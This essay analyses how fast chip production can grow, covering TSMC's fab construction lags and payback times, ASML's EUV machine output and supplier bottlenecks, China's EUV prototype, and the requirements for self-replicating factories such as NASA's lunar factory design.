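A cleanroom needs a roof before builders can fit it out, and it must be clean and free of vibration before engineers can install a lithography machine. The machines are also hard to transport. VerWey notes that a single EUV machine travelled in 40 freight containers, spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. After installation, engineers adjust each machine until it gives the same results as equivalent machines in a working fab. They then run test wafers through the whole process, and customers check that their designs work before ordering in volume.

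TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. At least a year and a half will therefore pass between the finished building and the first volume production. Constructing the building faster, even instantly, would not shorten that interval.

The time a wafer spends in process also slows the ramp. When engineers change an early step to fix a defect, they may not know whether the final chip works until the wafer emerges two and a half months later. They can try many changes at once on different wafers, and measurements along the way give early hints. But if each full trial depends on the result of the last, they can run fewer than five a year. A fab can speed this up by letting test wafers skip the queues for machines, though this somewhat reduces its normal output.

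In the lag equation, a fab that opens after two and a half years and then ramps up steadily for a year and a half is roughly equivalent to one that opens at full capacity after three and a quarter years. These times are for a fab that copies an existing generation, but Wei told TSMC's investors that a new generation now takes five to seven years from development through construction to high-volume production.

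### How fast TSMC is expanding

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capital goods in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and its budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. Market Business News reports that it had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September. It must spend more than $19 billion in the final quarter to reach the lower end of its budget, compared with $13.84 billion in the third.

About 70–80% of TSMC's budget is for advanced processes. The company has roughly 20 building projects, compared with the usual four or five at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. SEMI expected work to begin on 18 new fabs worldwide in 2025, Semiconductor Digest reported. TSMC's total includes packaging plants, and the 13 projects in Taiwan will open over several years, so wafer capacity will rise less sharply than the number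 of projects suggests.

Spending has doubled while the number of projects has risen at least fourfold. One likely reason is that owners pay for the building first and for most of the machines later. If so, the largest bills are still to come, as analysts expect. Shanghai Metals Market reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts TSMC's capital spending in 2027 at $85 billion and UBS forecasts it at $90 billion.

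This spending adds little to chip supply in the short term. Wei told TSMC's investors in January that the 2026 budget, then $52–56 billion, would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The money was meant to supply customers in 2028 and 2029. Until then, the company is relying on its existing plants, getting more wafers out of them and converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work. To free space, it also plans to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers.

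TSMC's newest technology is growing much faster than the company as a whole. UDN reports that TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027. That growth is from a small base, because the 2 nm family entered volume production only at the end of 2025.

Revenue is a poor guide to how fast chip output is growing, because prices also change. TSMC's revenue grew by 35.9% in dollars in 2025, but Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that the average price of its wafers had risen by around 20%. Adjusting for that increase suggests that TSMC sold only about 13% more wafers. The figure is rough because TSMC also sells packaging and other services, but it is close to the 14% annual growth that SEMI forecasts for the world's advanced capacity.

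TSMC's executives mostly blame construction time for limiting how fast the company can expand. In April Wei said he was pressing both builders and toolmakers to deliver ahead of schedule. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans because TSMC involves its toolmakers well in advance. He was referring to plans the company had already made, not claiming that toolmakers could supply twice as much. Wei has also mentioned permits in Arizona and electricity supply in Taiwan. He says the gap between supply and demand is still "very big".

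### How long a fab takes to pay for another

A fab's payback time in money is the number of years it needs to earn the price of another fab. TSMC does not publish accounts for individual fabs, so this calculation relies on assumptions. Suppose a $25 billion fab sells 600,000 wafers a year at $20,000 each, and running it costs $8,000 per wafer in cash, including tax. The owner would keep 60% of revenue as operating cash flow, about the same share as TSMC kept in 2025, when it generated NT$2.3 trillion from revenue of NT$3.8 trillion.

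| Price per wafer | Revenue per year | Years of revenue to pay for another fab | Years of operating cash flow to pay for another fab | Doubling time if the owner reinvests all the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $9 billion | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 years |
| $20,000 | $12 billion | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 years |
| $30,000 | $18 billion | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 years |

The last column uses the lag equation with a lag of three and a quarter years. It assumes that wafer prices do not fall, that machines do not become more expensive, and that toolmakers can deliver as many machines as the owner can afford. None of these assumptions would be safe if the whole industry tried to grow at this rate. If the wafer price falls from $20,000 to $15,000, the payback period lengthens from three and a half years to six, so a glut quickly removes the money for further expansion.

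These payback times start when the fab reaches full output. The owner in the middle row waits about two and a half years for the first wafers and another year and a half for full output, so it recovers the original $25 billion roughly 6.7 years after breaking ground.

TSMC's company-wide accounts give a similar result. Its operating cash flow was about $73 billion in 2025, and its capital spending from 2021 through 2025 totaled $167 billion. At the 2025 rate, it could earn back those five years of investment in about 2.3 years. This is faster than the middle row, partly because fabs that TSMC paid for long ago still bring in cash.

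TSMC reinvests only part of what it earns. Capital spending took about 57% of operating cash flow in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. At that share, the fab in the middle row would take about six years to double its owner's capacity, instead of 4.1. TSMC also held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough for four more fabs at $25 billion each. A shortage of money is clearly not limiting its growth.

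A fab can earn enough to pay for a successor, but toolmakers still have to build the machines. By the time the fab in the middle row has earned $25 billion, it has shipped about two million wafers and made none of those machines. If the toolmakers are already at full capacity, one chipmaker can get more machines only by taking another's place in the queue.

In July, Wei said TSMC's 2026 budget had risen mainly because of stronger demand, but added that the company was also now buying its tools at inflated prices. Some of the extra spending therefore buys no extra capacity. Customers of the toolmaker ASML already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

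### Why owners hold back

A company that starts building a fab in 2026 has to predict how many chips its customers will want in 2029. In January, TSMC's Wei told investors that he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real, and that a careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months asking his customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, for evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances.

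Customers' forecasts are a poor basis for planning even when everybody is honest. If three chip designers each expect to win half of a market, together they will ask for one and a half times as many chips as the market can absorb. Wei seems to have meant something like this when he told TSMC's analysts that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". To avoid making chips that end up in storage, his staff also track the progress of the data centres that are supposed to use them.

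Idle capacity is expensive because most of the cost of a fab comes before the first sale and can't be cut when orders fall. Chipmakers commonly write off their machines over about five years. If the owner of the $25 billion fab writes off the entire cost this way, depreciation is $5 billion a year, or about $8,300 a wafer at 600,000 wafers a year. If the fab runs half empty, depreciation rises to about $16,700 a wafer, which leaves only about $3,300 of a $20,000 price for staff, power and chemicals.

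If TSMC builds too little capacity, customers may turn to Samsung or Intel, and several analysts pressed the company on this point. But a fab owner who builds too little still sells every wafer at a good price, while one who builds too much may lose money for years. So even a company that expects demand to grow quickly has reason to keep its capacity somewhat below its forecast. Huang describes TSMC's policy as "disciplined" planning to keep its fabs heavily used in good years and bad.

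The AI boom has made this caution harder to maintain, but it has also made TSMC more dependent on one kind of customer. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, who thinks chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending. He says this could happen if funding costs rose or AI companies decided to develop new models more slowly. TSMC could move some machines to other generations of chips, as it already does between 5 nm and 3 nm, but that only helps if customers want those chips.

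## Who builds the machines inside a fab, and how many they can build

A chipmaker that spends $25 billion on a fab buys most of the machines from five companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate deposition and etching, the American company KLA leads in inspection, and ASML leads in lithography. Buyers usually have at least one alternative. Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the older technology that still prints most layers of a chip. But only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. ASML's output therefore limits how many leading-edge fabs the world can equip in a year.

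### The firms behind one EUV machine

ASML designs, assembles and tests its machines, but about 80% of its bill of materials comes from other firms. About 900 suppliers make the parts and modules for its whole product range. Writers often give 5,100 as the number of companies behind an EUV machine, but that is ASML's total number of suppliers, and about 4,200 of them provide things that do not go into its products.

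Counts of parts are even less reliable. *Turtles All the Way Down* (Saville, 2026) puts an EUV machine at roughly 100,000 parts, but Trumpf, the German company that makes the laser, counts about 457,000 in the laser alone. Saville and Trumpf are presumably counting different things, perhaps finished modules and individual screws.

Trumpf's laser hits each droplet of tin twice, in a chamber that ASML develops in San Diego. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, and a much stronger one heats it until it gives off EUV light. Semiconductor Engineering reports that these light sources have an electrical efficiency of only a few percent. It also quotes Larry Melvin of the software company Synopsys, who says each mirror in the machine absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it. At that rate, six mirrors in a row pass on less than 5% of the light. A brighter source or more reflective mirrors would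 let the same machine print more wafers an hour.

The table, based on Saville's account, traces some of the other parts back through their makers. Saville runs a company that sells machining software, so he has a commercial interest in presenting machining as important, but his figures are unusually specific.

| Part or material | Maker | What the maker needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that hold the mirrors in the newest machines | VDL ETG, Netherlands | 20-tonne aluminium blocks, large milling machines, measuring machines 9 metres tall |
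| Mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany | Glass blanks, ion-beam polishers, measuring instruments |
| Blanks that barely expand when heated | Schott, Germany; Corning, United States | Special furnaces, months of processing |
| Ion-beam polishers | NTG and scia Systems, Germany | Machined and welded vacuum chambers |
| Instruments that measure the mirrors | Zygo, United States | Reference surfaces about as accurate as the mirrors themselves |

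VDL cuts each frame from a solid block, which takes 1,300 hours and removes 85% of the metal. Each EUV machine needs two frames. A milling machine running 6,000 hours a year could therefore cut the frames for about 2.3 EUV machines, so ten more EUV machines a year would require four or five more milling machines. Machine tools are easy to add in this case, although Lowe expected them to be the first bottleneck. Saville, who knows machining well, thinks any good workshop with the right equipment could cut the frames.

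The mirrors are much harder to make. Their surfaces can deviate from the ideal shape by no more than about 50 picometres, a quarter of the width of a silicon atom. Zeiss grinds each mirror roughly to shape, then measures the surface, removes the errors with a beam of ions, lets the mirror settle to an even temperature and measures again. Saville says a mirror needs between ten and fifty rounds of this correction, each lasting several days. Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, is ASML's only source of them, and ASML owns about a quarter of it.

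Saville concludes that money can't speed up this work, because each mirror's corrections have to be made in order. That is a good reason to expect a long construction lag, but it doesn't limit how many mirrors Zeiss can work on at once. Suppose a mirror needs 30 rounds of four days each. It then takes about four months, so each place on the production line can finish three mirrors a year. Equipping 65 machines a year with six mirrors each would take 130 places, and a 30% increase would take 39 more. If a mirror spends one day of each round under the ion beam and the other three settling or being measured, one polisher can serve four places, so the extra 39 would need ten more polishers. According to Saville, the two firms that make polishers each build fewer than ten a year. They could probably supply ten more for Zeiss, but not a hundred without first expanding their own workshops.

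Skilled people are the other constraint. Saville estimates that only a few thousand people in the world can work at this precision, and that training one takes 10 to 14 years, including university. A supplier that wants to double its output within three years therefore has to make its experts more productive or give some of their work to less experienced staff or machines.

### How many EUV machines ASML sells

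Most EUV machines in use are "low-NA" models, where NA is numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics gather. The newer "high-NA" models gather more light and print finer patterns, but ASML does not expect them to support high-volume production until 2027. ASML's *Financial performance* gives the sales for 2024 and 2025, and its second-quarter results (ASML, 2026) give the plans for later years.

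| Year | Low-NA machines | High-NA machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | No target given | Capacity |
| 2027 | About 85 | No target given | Planned, 30% above 2026 |
| 2028 | About 110 | No target given | Under investigation, another 30% |

The 2028 figure would be about 104 if ASML meant 30% of its 2026 capacity both times. In October, ASML said it was looking for ways to exceed this increase because its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

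Other accounts often give different numbers. Saville expected about 90 EUV machines in 2026, which is closer to ASML's plan for 2027. The annual report gives three easily confused totals for 2025: 535 systems of all kinds, 327 lithography systems and 48 EUV systems. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports sales of 121 lithography machines in the third quarter, including 17 EUV machines. That rate would be 68 EUV machines a year, which fits ASML's plan.

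ASML's EUV output will have grown by an average of about 17% a year between 2018, when it sold 18 machines, and 2026. The rise from 44 low-NA machines to about 65 is almost 50% in a year, but part of that is a recovery, because ASML's accounts show that it sold 53 EUV machines in 2023, before sales fell.

### What holds back ASML's expansion

ASML plans to fit the increase into its existing buildings, with no new cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's transcript of its investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This makes a 30% increase fairly quick. Further increases would eventually require new buildings, and ASML planned to start work on a campus in Eindhoven in 2026.

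ASML could easily afford to build more. Its spending on property, plant and equipment fell from €2.1 billion in 2024 to €1.6 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was about 12% of its operating cash flow, compared with 57% at TSMC. ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. The comparison with TSMC is a little unfair because ASML mainly assembles machines, so much of the investment has to happen at its suppliers Zeiss, Trumpf and VDL.

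An assembler grows only as fast as its slowest essential supplier. If each of 900 suppliers had a 99.9% chance of expanding on time, there would be only about a 41% chance that all of them did. ASML can reduce this risk by keeping stocks of parts and finding second suppliers, but it has no second supplier for the mirrors.

The suppliers also have to worry about a slump. ASML expects them to build for steep long-term growth and still be able to survive swings in orders. A workshop with 100 employees may be reluctant to double in size for a boom that could end before its new polishers are ready. For now, demand is strong. ASML (2026) reported €7.4 billion of EUV orders in the last quarter of 2025. The 17 machines it sold in the third quarter of 2026 brought in about €240 million each, and at that price the orders would cover roughly 30 machines. ASML sold 48 in all of 2025.

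### From machines to fabs

The number of EUV machines in a fab depends on how many EUV passes each wafer needs and how fast the machines print. ASML's current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, is rated at 220 wafers an hour, but it often runs slower because the finest patterns need a larger dose of light and so a longer exposure. Chipmakers do not publish the number of passes or the actual speed, so the table uses several values for each. It assumes a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and machines that run 600 hours a month.

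| EUV passes per wafer | Average wafers per hour | EUV machines needed | Fabs equipped by 65 machines | Fabs equipped by 110 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 8 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 110 | 16 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 110 | 19 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 25 | 75 | 28 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The second and third rows, which are more realistic than the first, imply that ASML's 2026 output can equip three or four large fabs. Some of the machines go to memory makers, which accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter. If EUV machines were split in the same proportion, there would be enough for about two new processor fabs a year under the second row's assumptions.

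Elon Musk's eventual target of 1 million wafers a month for the Terafab would take about 300 EUV machines under the assumptions of the second row, roughly as many as ASML has ever sold. Even if he bought every low-NA machine that ASML hopes to make from 2026 through 2028, he would have only 260.

The other way to work out the ceiling is to divide each year's new machines by the number already in use. ASML's accounts from 2018 to the end of 2025 add up to about 300 EUV machines. Hardly any of its new machines replace worn-out ones, since about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

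| Year | New machines if ASML expands | Machines at year-end | Growth if ASML expands | Growth if ASML stays at 65 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 18% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 15% |

At 23% a year, the installed base of machines doubles in about three and a third years. If ASML stopped increasing its output, that growth rate would keep falling. If ASML raised its output by 30% every year, the growth rate would gradually approach 30% too, and the doubling time would fall to about 2.6 years.

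SEMI forecasts that advanced chip capacity will grow 14% a year, which is lower than any of the figures for the next three years if ASML expands. The forecasts are compatible because many EUV machines go to memory makers and newer generations of processors need more EUV passes per wafer.

### Getting more from the same machines

Speeding up 300 machines by 10% adds as much capacity as 30 new machines, almost half of ASML's output for 2026. ASML sells upgrades that do this in the customer's fab, so the customer doesn't need a new building or a place in the queue. In 2025, it carried out so many upgrades that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from machine sales to service. New models are also getting faster. The NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current model, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's specification for the current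 model is slightly lower. Counts of machines therefore understate the growth of EUV capacity. However, a faster lithography machine does not help a fab whose etching machines are already at their limit.

A chipmaker can also print fewer layers with EUV. If it cut EUV passes from 20 to 16, the same machines could handle 25% more wafers. Older DUV machines can print some of the finer layers by splitting the pattern into two or four exposures, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that fabs already reserve EUV for the most critical layers. Each extra exposure requires more deposition and etching and adds chances to spoil the wafer. The fab also needs enough DUV machines. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced kind in 2026 and plans the same 30% increases for them.

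ASML instead expects the number of EUV layers to rise with TSMC's A14 generation and more sharply with the next, A10, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Going from 20 passes to 25 would cut the number of wafers a given set of machines can process by a fifth, cancelling most of a year's growth. High-NA machines may eventually help because one high-NA exposure can replace two or three low-NA ones. Intel and Samsung plan to use them in production from 2028, and TSMC from 2030 or 2031.

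The quickest way to make more AI chips is to take capacity away from phones and laptops. A fab that makes 3 nm phone processors can switch to 3 nm AI processors by changing the masks and keeping the same machines. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Logic dies do the computing, and "advanced" means the 3 nm and 5 nm generations.

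Epoch puts the total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so those four companies used about 400,000. One fab starting 50,000 wafers a month could have made them all in eight months. At 20 passes per wafer, the work required only 10 to 15 EUV machines, depending on how fast the machines ran. A shortage of EUV machines can hardly have limited the supply of AI processors in 2025.

That spare capacity would not last long. If the number of wafers needed for AI chips doubled every year while supply grew by 14% a year, their share of advanced wafers would rise from 12% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, 37% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. They would need every advanced wafer in the world before the end of 2029. Phone makers would resist well before then, by paying more for their chips or signing long contracts. Once AI chips' share stopped rising, their production could grow only as fast as total wafer production.

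### Packaging and memory

According to the same Epoch estimate, the four designers also used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. CoWoS is TSMC's process for mounting the processor and the memory together on one base.

Epoch infers that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The high percentages alone don't prove this, because manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages mostly for AI chips, and AI companies would use nearly all of them even in a glut. But the percentages do show that AI companies could take little more memory or packaging from other buyers, whereas they could outbid phone makers for wafers. Supplies of memory, packaging and wafers were also reportedly tight, so Epoch is probably right.

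For these estimates, Epoch AI infers the number of chips from companies' revenue, then converts it into wafers and packages using estimates of die size, yield and memory per chip. Its *AI Chip Components* warns that the supply left over after subtracting the four companies' use is not necessarily spare capacity, because it may include other buyers' purchases, stockpiles and errors. Such errors are unlikely to change the conclusion, because the gap between 12% and 90% is so wide.

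Packaging is also an example of how a bottleneck moves. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many. Over the same period, the number of EUV machines rose by about 45%. Packaging capacity can grow much faster because packaging uses coarser patterns and its plants cost less. Once there is enough of it, however, AI chip output is limited by the supply of memory or processor wafers, and building another packaging plant doesn't increase it.

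Memory makers can respond to an HBM shortage by converting production lines from ordinary memory, which makes ordinary memory scarcer. They also need EUV machines for some layers of their newer chips, so they compete with processor makers for ASML's output. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026.

By late 2026, shortages had spread along most of the chip supply chain. Packaging and chip testers were already scarce in July, and TSMC's conversion of 5 nm machines suggests that 3 nm wafer capacity was tight too. New fabs were waiting mainly for their buildings, but ASML's October statement indicates that a shortage of lithography machines will add to the delay in 2027 and 2028. Packaging was probably still the tightest stage for AI chips in mid-2026, but on present plans, wafers and lithography machines will limit output for longer because their capacity takes the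 longest to expand.

### The chips inside chipmaking machines

EUV machines contain chips in their sensors, motor controls and computers. Toolmakers do not publish how much they spend on chips, but a rough calculation shows that the amount is small compared with the chip industry's output. ASML spent €11.4 billion making the systems it sold in 2025. If a tenth of that went on chips, which is probably too high, the bill would be about $1.3 billion, or roughly 1% of TSMC's revenue. ASML accounts for about a fifth of the world's sales of chipmaking machines. If other toolmakers spent on chips at the same rate relative to sales, the total would be $6–7 billion, less than 1% of world chip sales of roughly $800 billion.

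Toolmakers nevertheless ran short of chips in 2021 and 2022. Demand for electronics had surged during the pandemic, and suppliers could not get enough of the cheap, older kinds of chip that go into controllers and power supplies. Applied Materials lost sales as a result, and some toolmakers warned customers to expect waits of up to 18 months. In April 2022 Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, told investors that a large industrial company was buying washing machines to take out the chips.

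The missing chips made up a tiny share of world output, but a machine worth many millions of dollars could not ship without them. The shortage also made itself worse for a while, since fewer machines meant fewer new chips. Giving toolmakers priority would have left other buyers with only slightly fewer chips. The machines needed much simpler chips from older fabs, so more AI processors would not have helped.

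### China's attempt to copy the machine

Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so it is trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Matching the quality of Zeiss's optics was one of the main difficulties.

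On that schedule, going from a prototype to the first working chips would take three to five years, and Chinese toolmakers would then have to learn to build the machines in quantity. ASML had its first EUV prototype in the early 2000s and introduced the NXE series in 2013, but its customers did not produce commercial chips with EUV until 2019.

China has had advantages that ASML did not, since it knows the design works and has been able to study parts from older machines. But it lacks the help of Zeiss, Trumpf and most of ASML's other suppliers. Someone with those companies' drawings, staff and cooperation could probably copy the machine much sooner. The evidence is weak because the project is secret and Reuters relied on anonymous sources.

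Knowing how an EUV machine works has not been enough to build a useful one quickly. So for most of the next decade, new EUV capacity will likely come mainly from ASML and its existing suppliers, unless AI greatly shortens the time others need to learn their work.

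## What full self-replication would require

Production is self-replicating if a set of machines can make every kind of machine in the set, given raw materials and energy. The supply chain for an EUV machine goes back to machine tools, whose controls contain chips made in a fab. For a fab to replicate itself, the set has to include every kind of machine in this loop.

Most designs for such a set are for the Moon. Every kilogram brought from Earth is expensive, so designers have to list what their factory can't make for itself.

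### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

John von Neumann, whose growth model describes an economy that makes its own inputs, also asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. His design has four parts. A constructor (A) can build any machine from a description of it, a copier (B) duplicates descriptions, and a controller (C) runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description (D) that contains instructions for building A, B and C.

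The controller first has the constructor follow D, which produces a second A, B and C. It then has the copier duplicate D and attaches the duplicate to the new machine:

(A + B + C + D) + spare parts → 2 × (A + B + C + D)

D describes only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates D without interpreting it. This answers the old objection that a machine's complete description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) points out that cells work in the same way, reading DNA to build proteins and copying it separately.

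Von Neumann proved that a machine can, in principle, make something as complex as itself. He imagined a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and showed that a pattern on the grid could construct any pattern of a certain class, including itself. Another objection to self-replication, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, is usually illustrated with the example in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Von Neumann's proof shows that this does not hold as a general rule.

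The proof leaves out most of the engineering. In von Neumann's mechanical version, the machine moves among spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the instructions, and throws it back if it is the wrong kind. The parts are free and already fairly complicated. NASA's team mentions an extreme case in which a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. So a claim that a machine can copy itself means little without a list of the parts it starts with.

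Von Neumann's design also leaves out time, precision and energy. Suppose a machine consists of 100,000 parts of 1,000 equally common kinds, and takes ten seconds to pick up and check a part. It would check 1,000 parts on average to find each one it needed, so one copy would take about 32 years. The spare parts in the design fit perfectly, whereas a real lathe cuts slightly inaccurate screws, which would make the next lathe less accurate. If errors grew by 1% with every generation, they would double in 70 generations. Toolmakers prevent this by measuring and correcting their work, so a self-replicating set has to include measuring instruments at least as good as the original ones. The set also has to supply the energy for all this work, whereas von Neumann's machine never runs out.

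According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), theorists have formally proved that self-replicating machines can exist, but a useful one would need a lot of computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing.

### Closure of matter, energy and information

Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make. NASA divides the requirement into three kinds: matter closure, which means the system can obtain and shape all the materials it consists of; energy closure, which means it can supply enough power in the right form; and information closure, which means it can direct all the work without outside help. Ellery states the last two as inequalities. The system must generate more energy than it uses, and its specification must not exceed what it can store and process.

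A factory can have one of these without the others. For example, people on Earth could operate a lunar factory by remote control, so that it made all its own parts but relied on people for its decisions. NASA's team also considered putting a crew inside, since factories with people in them can replicate too. But then the system has to feed and house the crew, and double the crew whenever it doubles the factory.

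Even for matter alone, a single percentage can mislead. Suppose a machine contains 96 tonnes of frames and panels worth $20 a kilogram and 4 tonnes of electronics and instruments worth $2,000 a kilogram. A factory that makes only the frames and panels has 96% closure by mass but about 19% by value. Closure by number of parts would differ again, depending on how many screws are in the frames. A factory that can make bearings must also make as many as a copy contains, and make them in time.

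Adding a machine to fill a gap can open new gaps, because the new machine has parts too. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of parts, and the equipment for making each kind adds m further kinds on average. The equipment for those adds more again, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − m)

With m = 0.5, the design ends up with 2,000 kinds of parts, and with m = 0.9, 10,000. If m is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Designers can lower m by reusing the same few parts. Ellery wants one type of electric motor to drive pumps, lathes, drills, rovers and 3D printers, because being able to make the motor solves much of the problem of making all of them.

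The list must end somewhere, because the world's industries together make all the machines they use. NASA's team took this as evidence that full closure is possible, but said nobody knew how small such an economy could be.

### NASA's lunar factory

For about ten weeks in the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California worked on a design for a factory that would land on the Moon and grow there. Robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs and mine the ground around it. A chemical plant would extract the elements, workshops would turn them into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the same project and include electronic components among the workshops' products.

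The initial factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes and make its own weight in equipment every year. Both figures are assumptions, although they are the study's best-known results. The team chose 100 tonnes because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried, because some chemical equipment would not work well at a smaller scale, and because it lay between earlier estimates for other designs. It chose one year for similar reasons.

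The team then estimated that the components would total 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. These ranges are consistent with a 100-tonne seed, but they are so wide that many other sizes would fit too. NASA calls the estimates crude and says they are meant as a proof of principle. Storing the full description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was a huge amount in 1980 but now fits on a phone, so storage is no longer an obstacle to information closure. Making robots that can repair each other on the Moon is still an obstacle to full self-replication.

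Growth depends heavily on how the factories cooperate. NASA gives two cases, both starting with a year of setting up:

| Working years since landing | Factories if each builds its own copy | Factories if all work on the next copy together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |

Cooperation helps because each new factory starts work as soon as it is complete. With many factories, growth matches the lag equation with b equal to 1 and no lag, which gives a doubling time of 0.69 years. According to the study's summary, output in the cooperative case could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten working years. In the accompanying table, each working year takes two calendar years, so output would reach that level 20 years after landing.

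The 90–96% closure often associated with NASA's team comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate themselves. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle but that partial closure might make more sense at first.

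It did calculate how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain the right elements:

soil needed per kilogram of machine = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the lunar soil in NASA's table, and the team assumed the factory would recover 93% of each element. If copper were 1% of a machine, each kilogram of machine would require about 750 kg of soil. Iron makes up 13% of the soil, so a machine that was half iron would need only 4 kg of soil per kilogram to supply its iron.

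The team's own design, which uses 18 elements, would need 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. A mix of 84 elements based on American industry would need almost 3,000 kg. In both cases the factory could get more than 90% of its material from 14 kg of soil or less. The last few percent of closure therefore require far more soil than the first 90, and a designer who wants full closure should avoid rare elements. That is difficult in chipmaking, which uses dozens of elements in its chips, lasers and chemicals.

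### The last 4%

Even with 96% closure, a 100-tonne system needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. Ten doublings turn one system into 1,024, and the 1,023 new copies require 4,092 tonnes of imports, about half of them for the tenth doubling.

Now suppose the supplier can send only 40 tonnes a year. That is enough for ten copies, so the system can add at most ten copies a year, however fast it could otherwise copy itself.

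| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for ten doublings | Copies a year with 40 tonnes of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 10 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 400 |

The limit on imports is easy to miss at first because the system can double every year for five years before it slows. With 96% closure, it needs only 4, 8, 16 and 32 tonnes of imports in its first four years, well below what the shipments supply. If it stores the surplus, it can double again in the fifth year and almost double in the sixth. After that it grows by ten copies a year. After ten years it has received 400 tonnes and consists of 101 systems, compared with 1,024 if imports had been unlimited.

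Higher closure raises the number of copies made each year, but growth stays linear as long as imports are fixed and every copy needs some. If imports grow, the system can eventually grow at the same rate. If the supply of advanced chips grew by 14% a year, as SEMI forecasts, an automated economy that depended on outside supply for those chips could not grow faster than that for long. It could grow faster for a while by outbidding other buyers or by using fewer chips in each copy. If imports grew by 14% a year and the amount each copy needed fell by 20% a year, the number of new copies would rise by about 43% a year.

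### How later designs get their chips

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) presents the most explicit plan for reducing imports over time, in the form of a spreadsheet model. The model begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself. This equipment uses poor alloys to make a second generation of machines, which are 2.5 times as heavy as the originals and less efficient. Later generations improve, much as industry has since the 1700s, and the sixth makes everything it needs.

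| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | Treatment of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | Imports all chips |
| 4 | 95% | Builds lithography machines, using chips from Earth |
| 5 | 99% | Makes its own simple chips |
| 6 | 100% | Makes everything locally |

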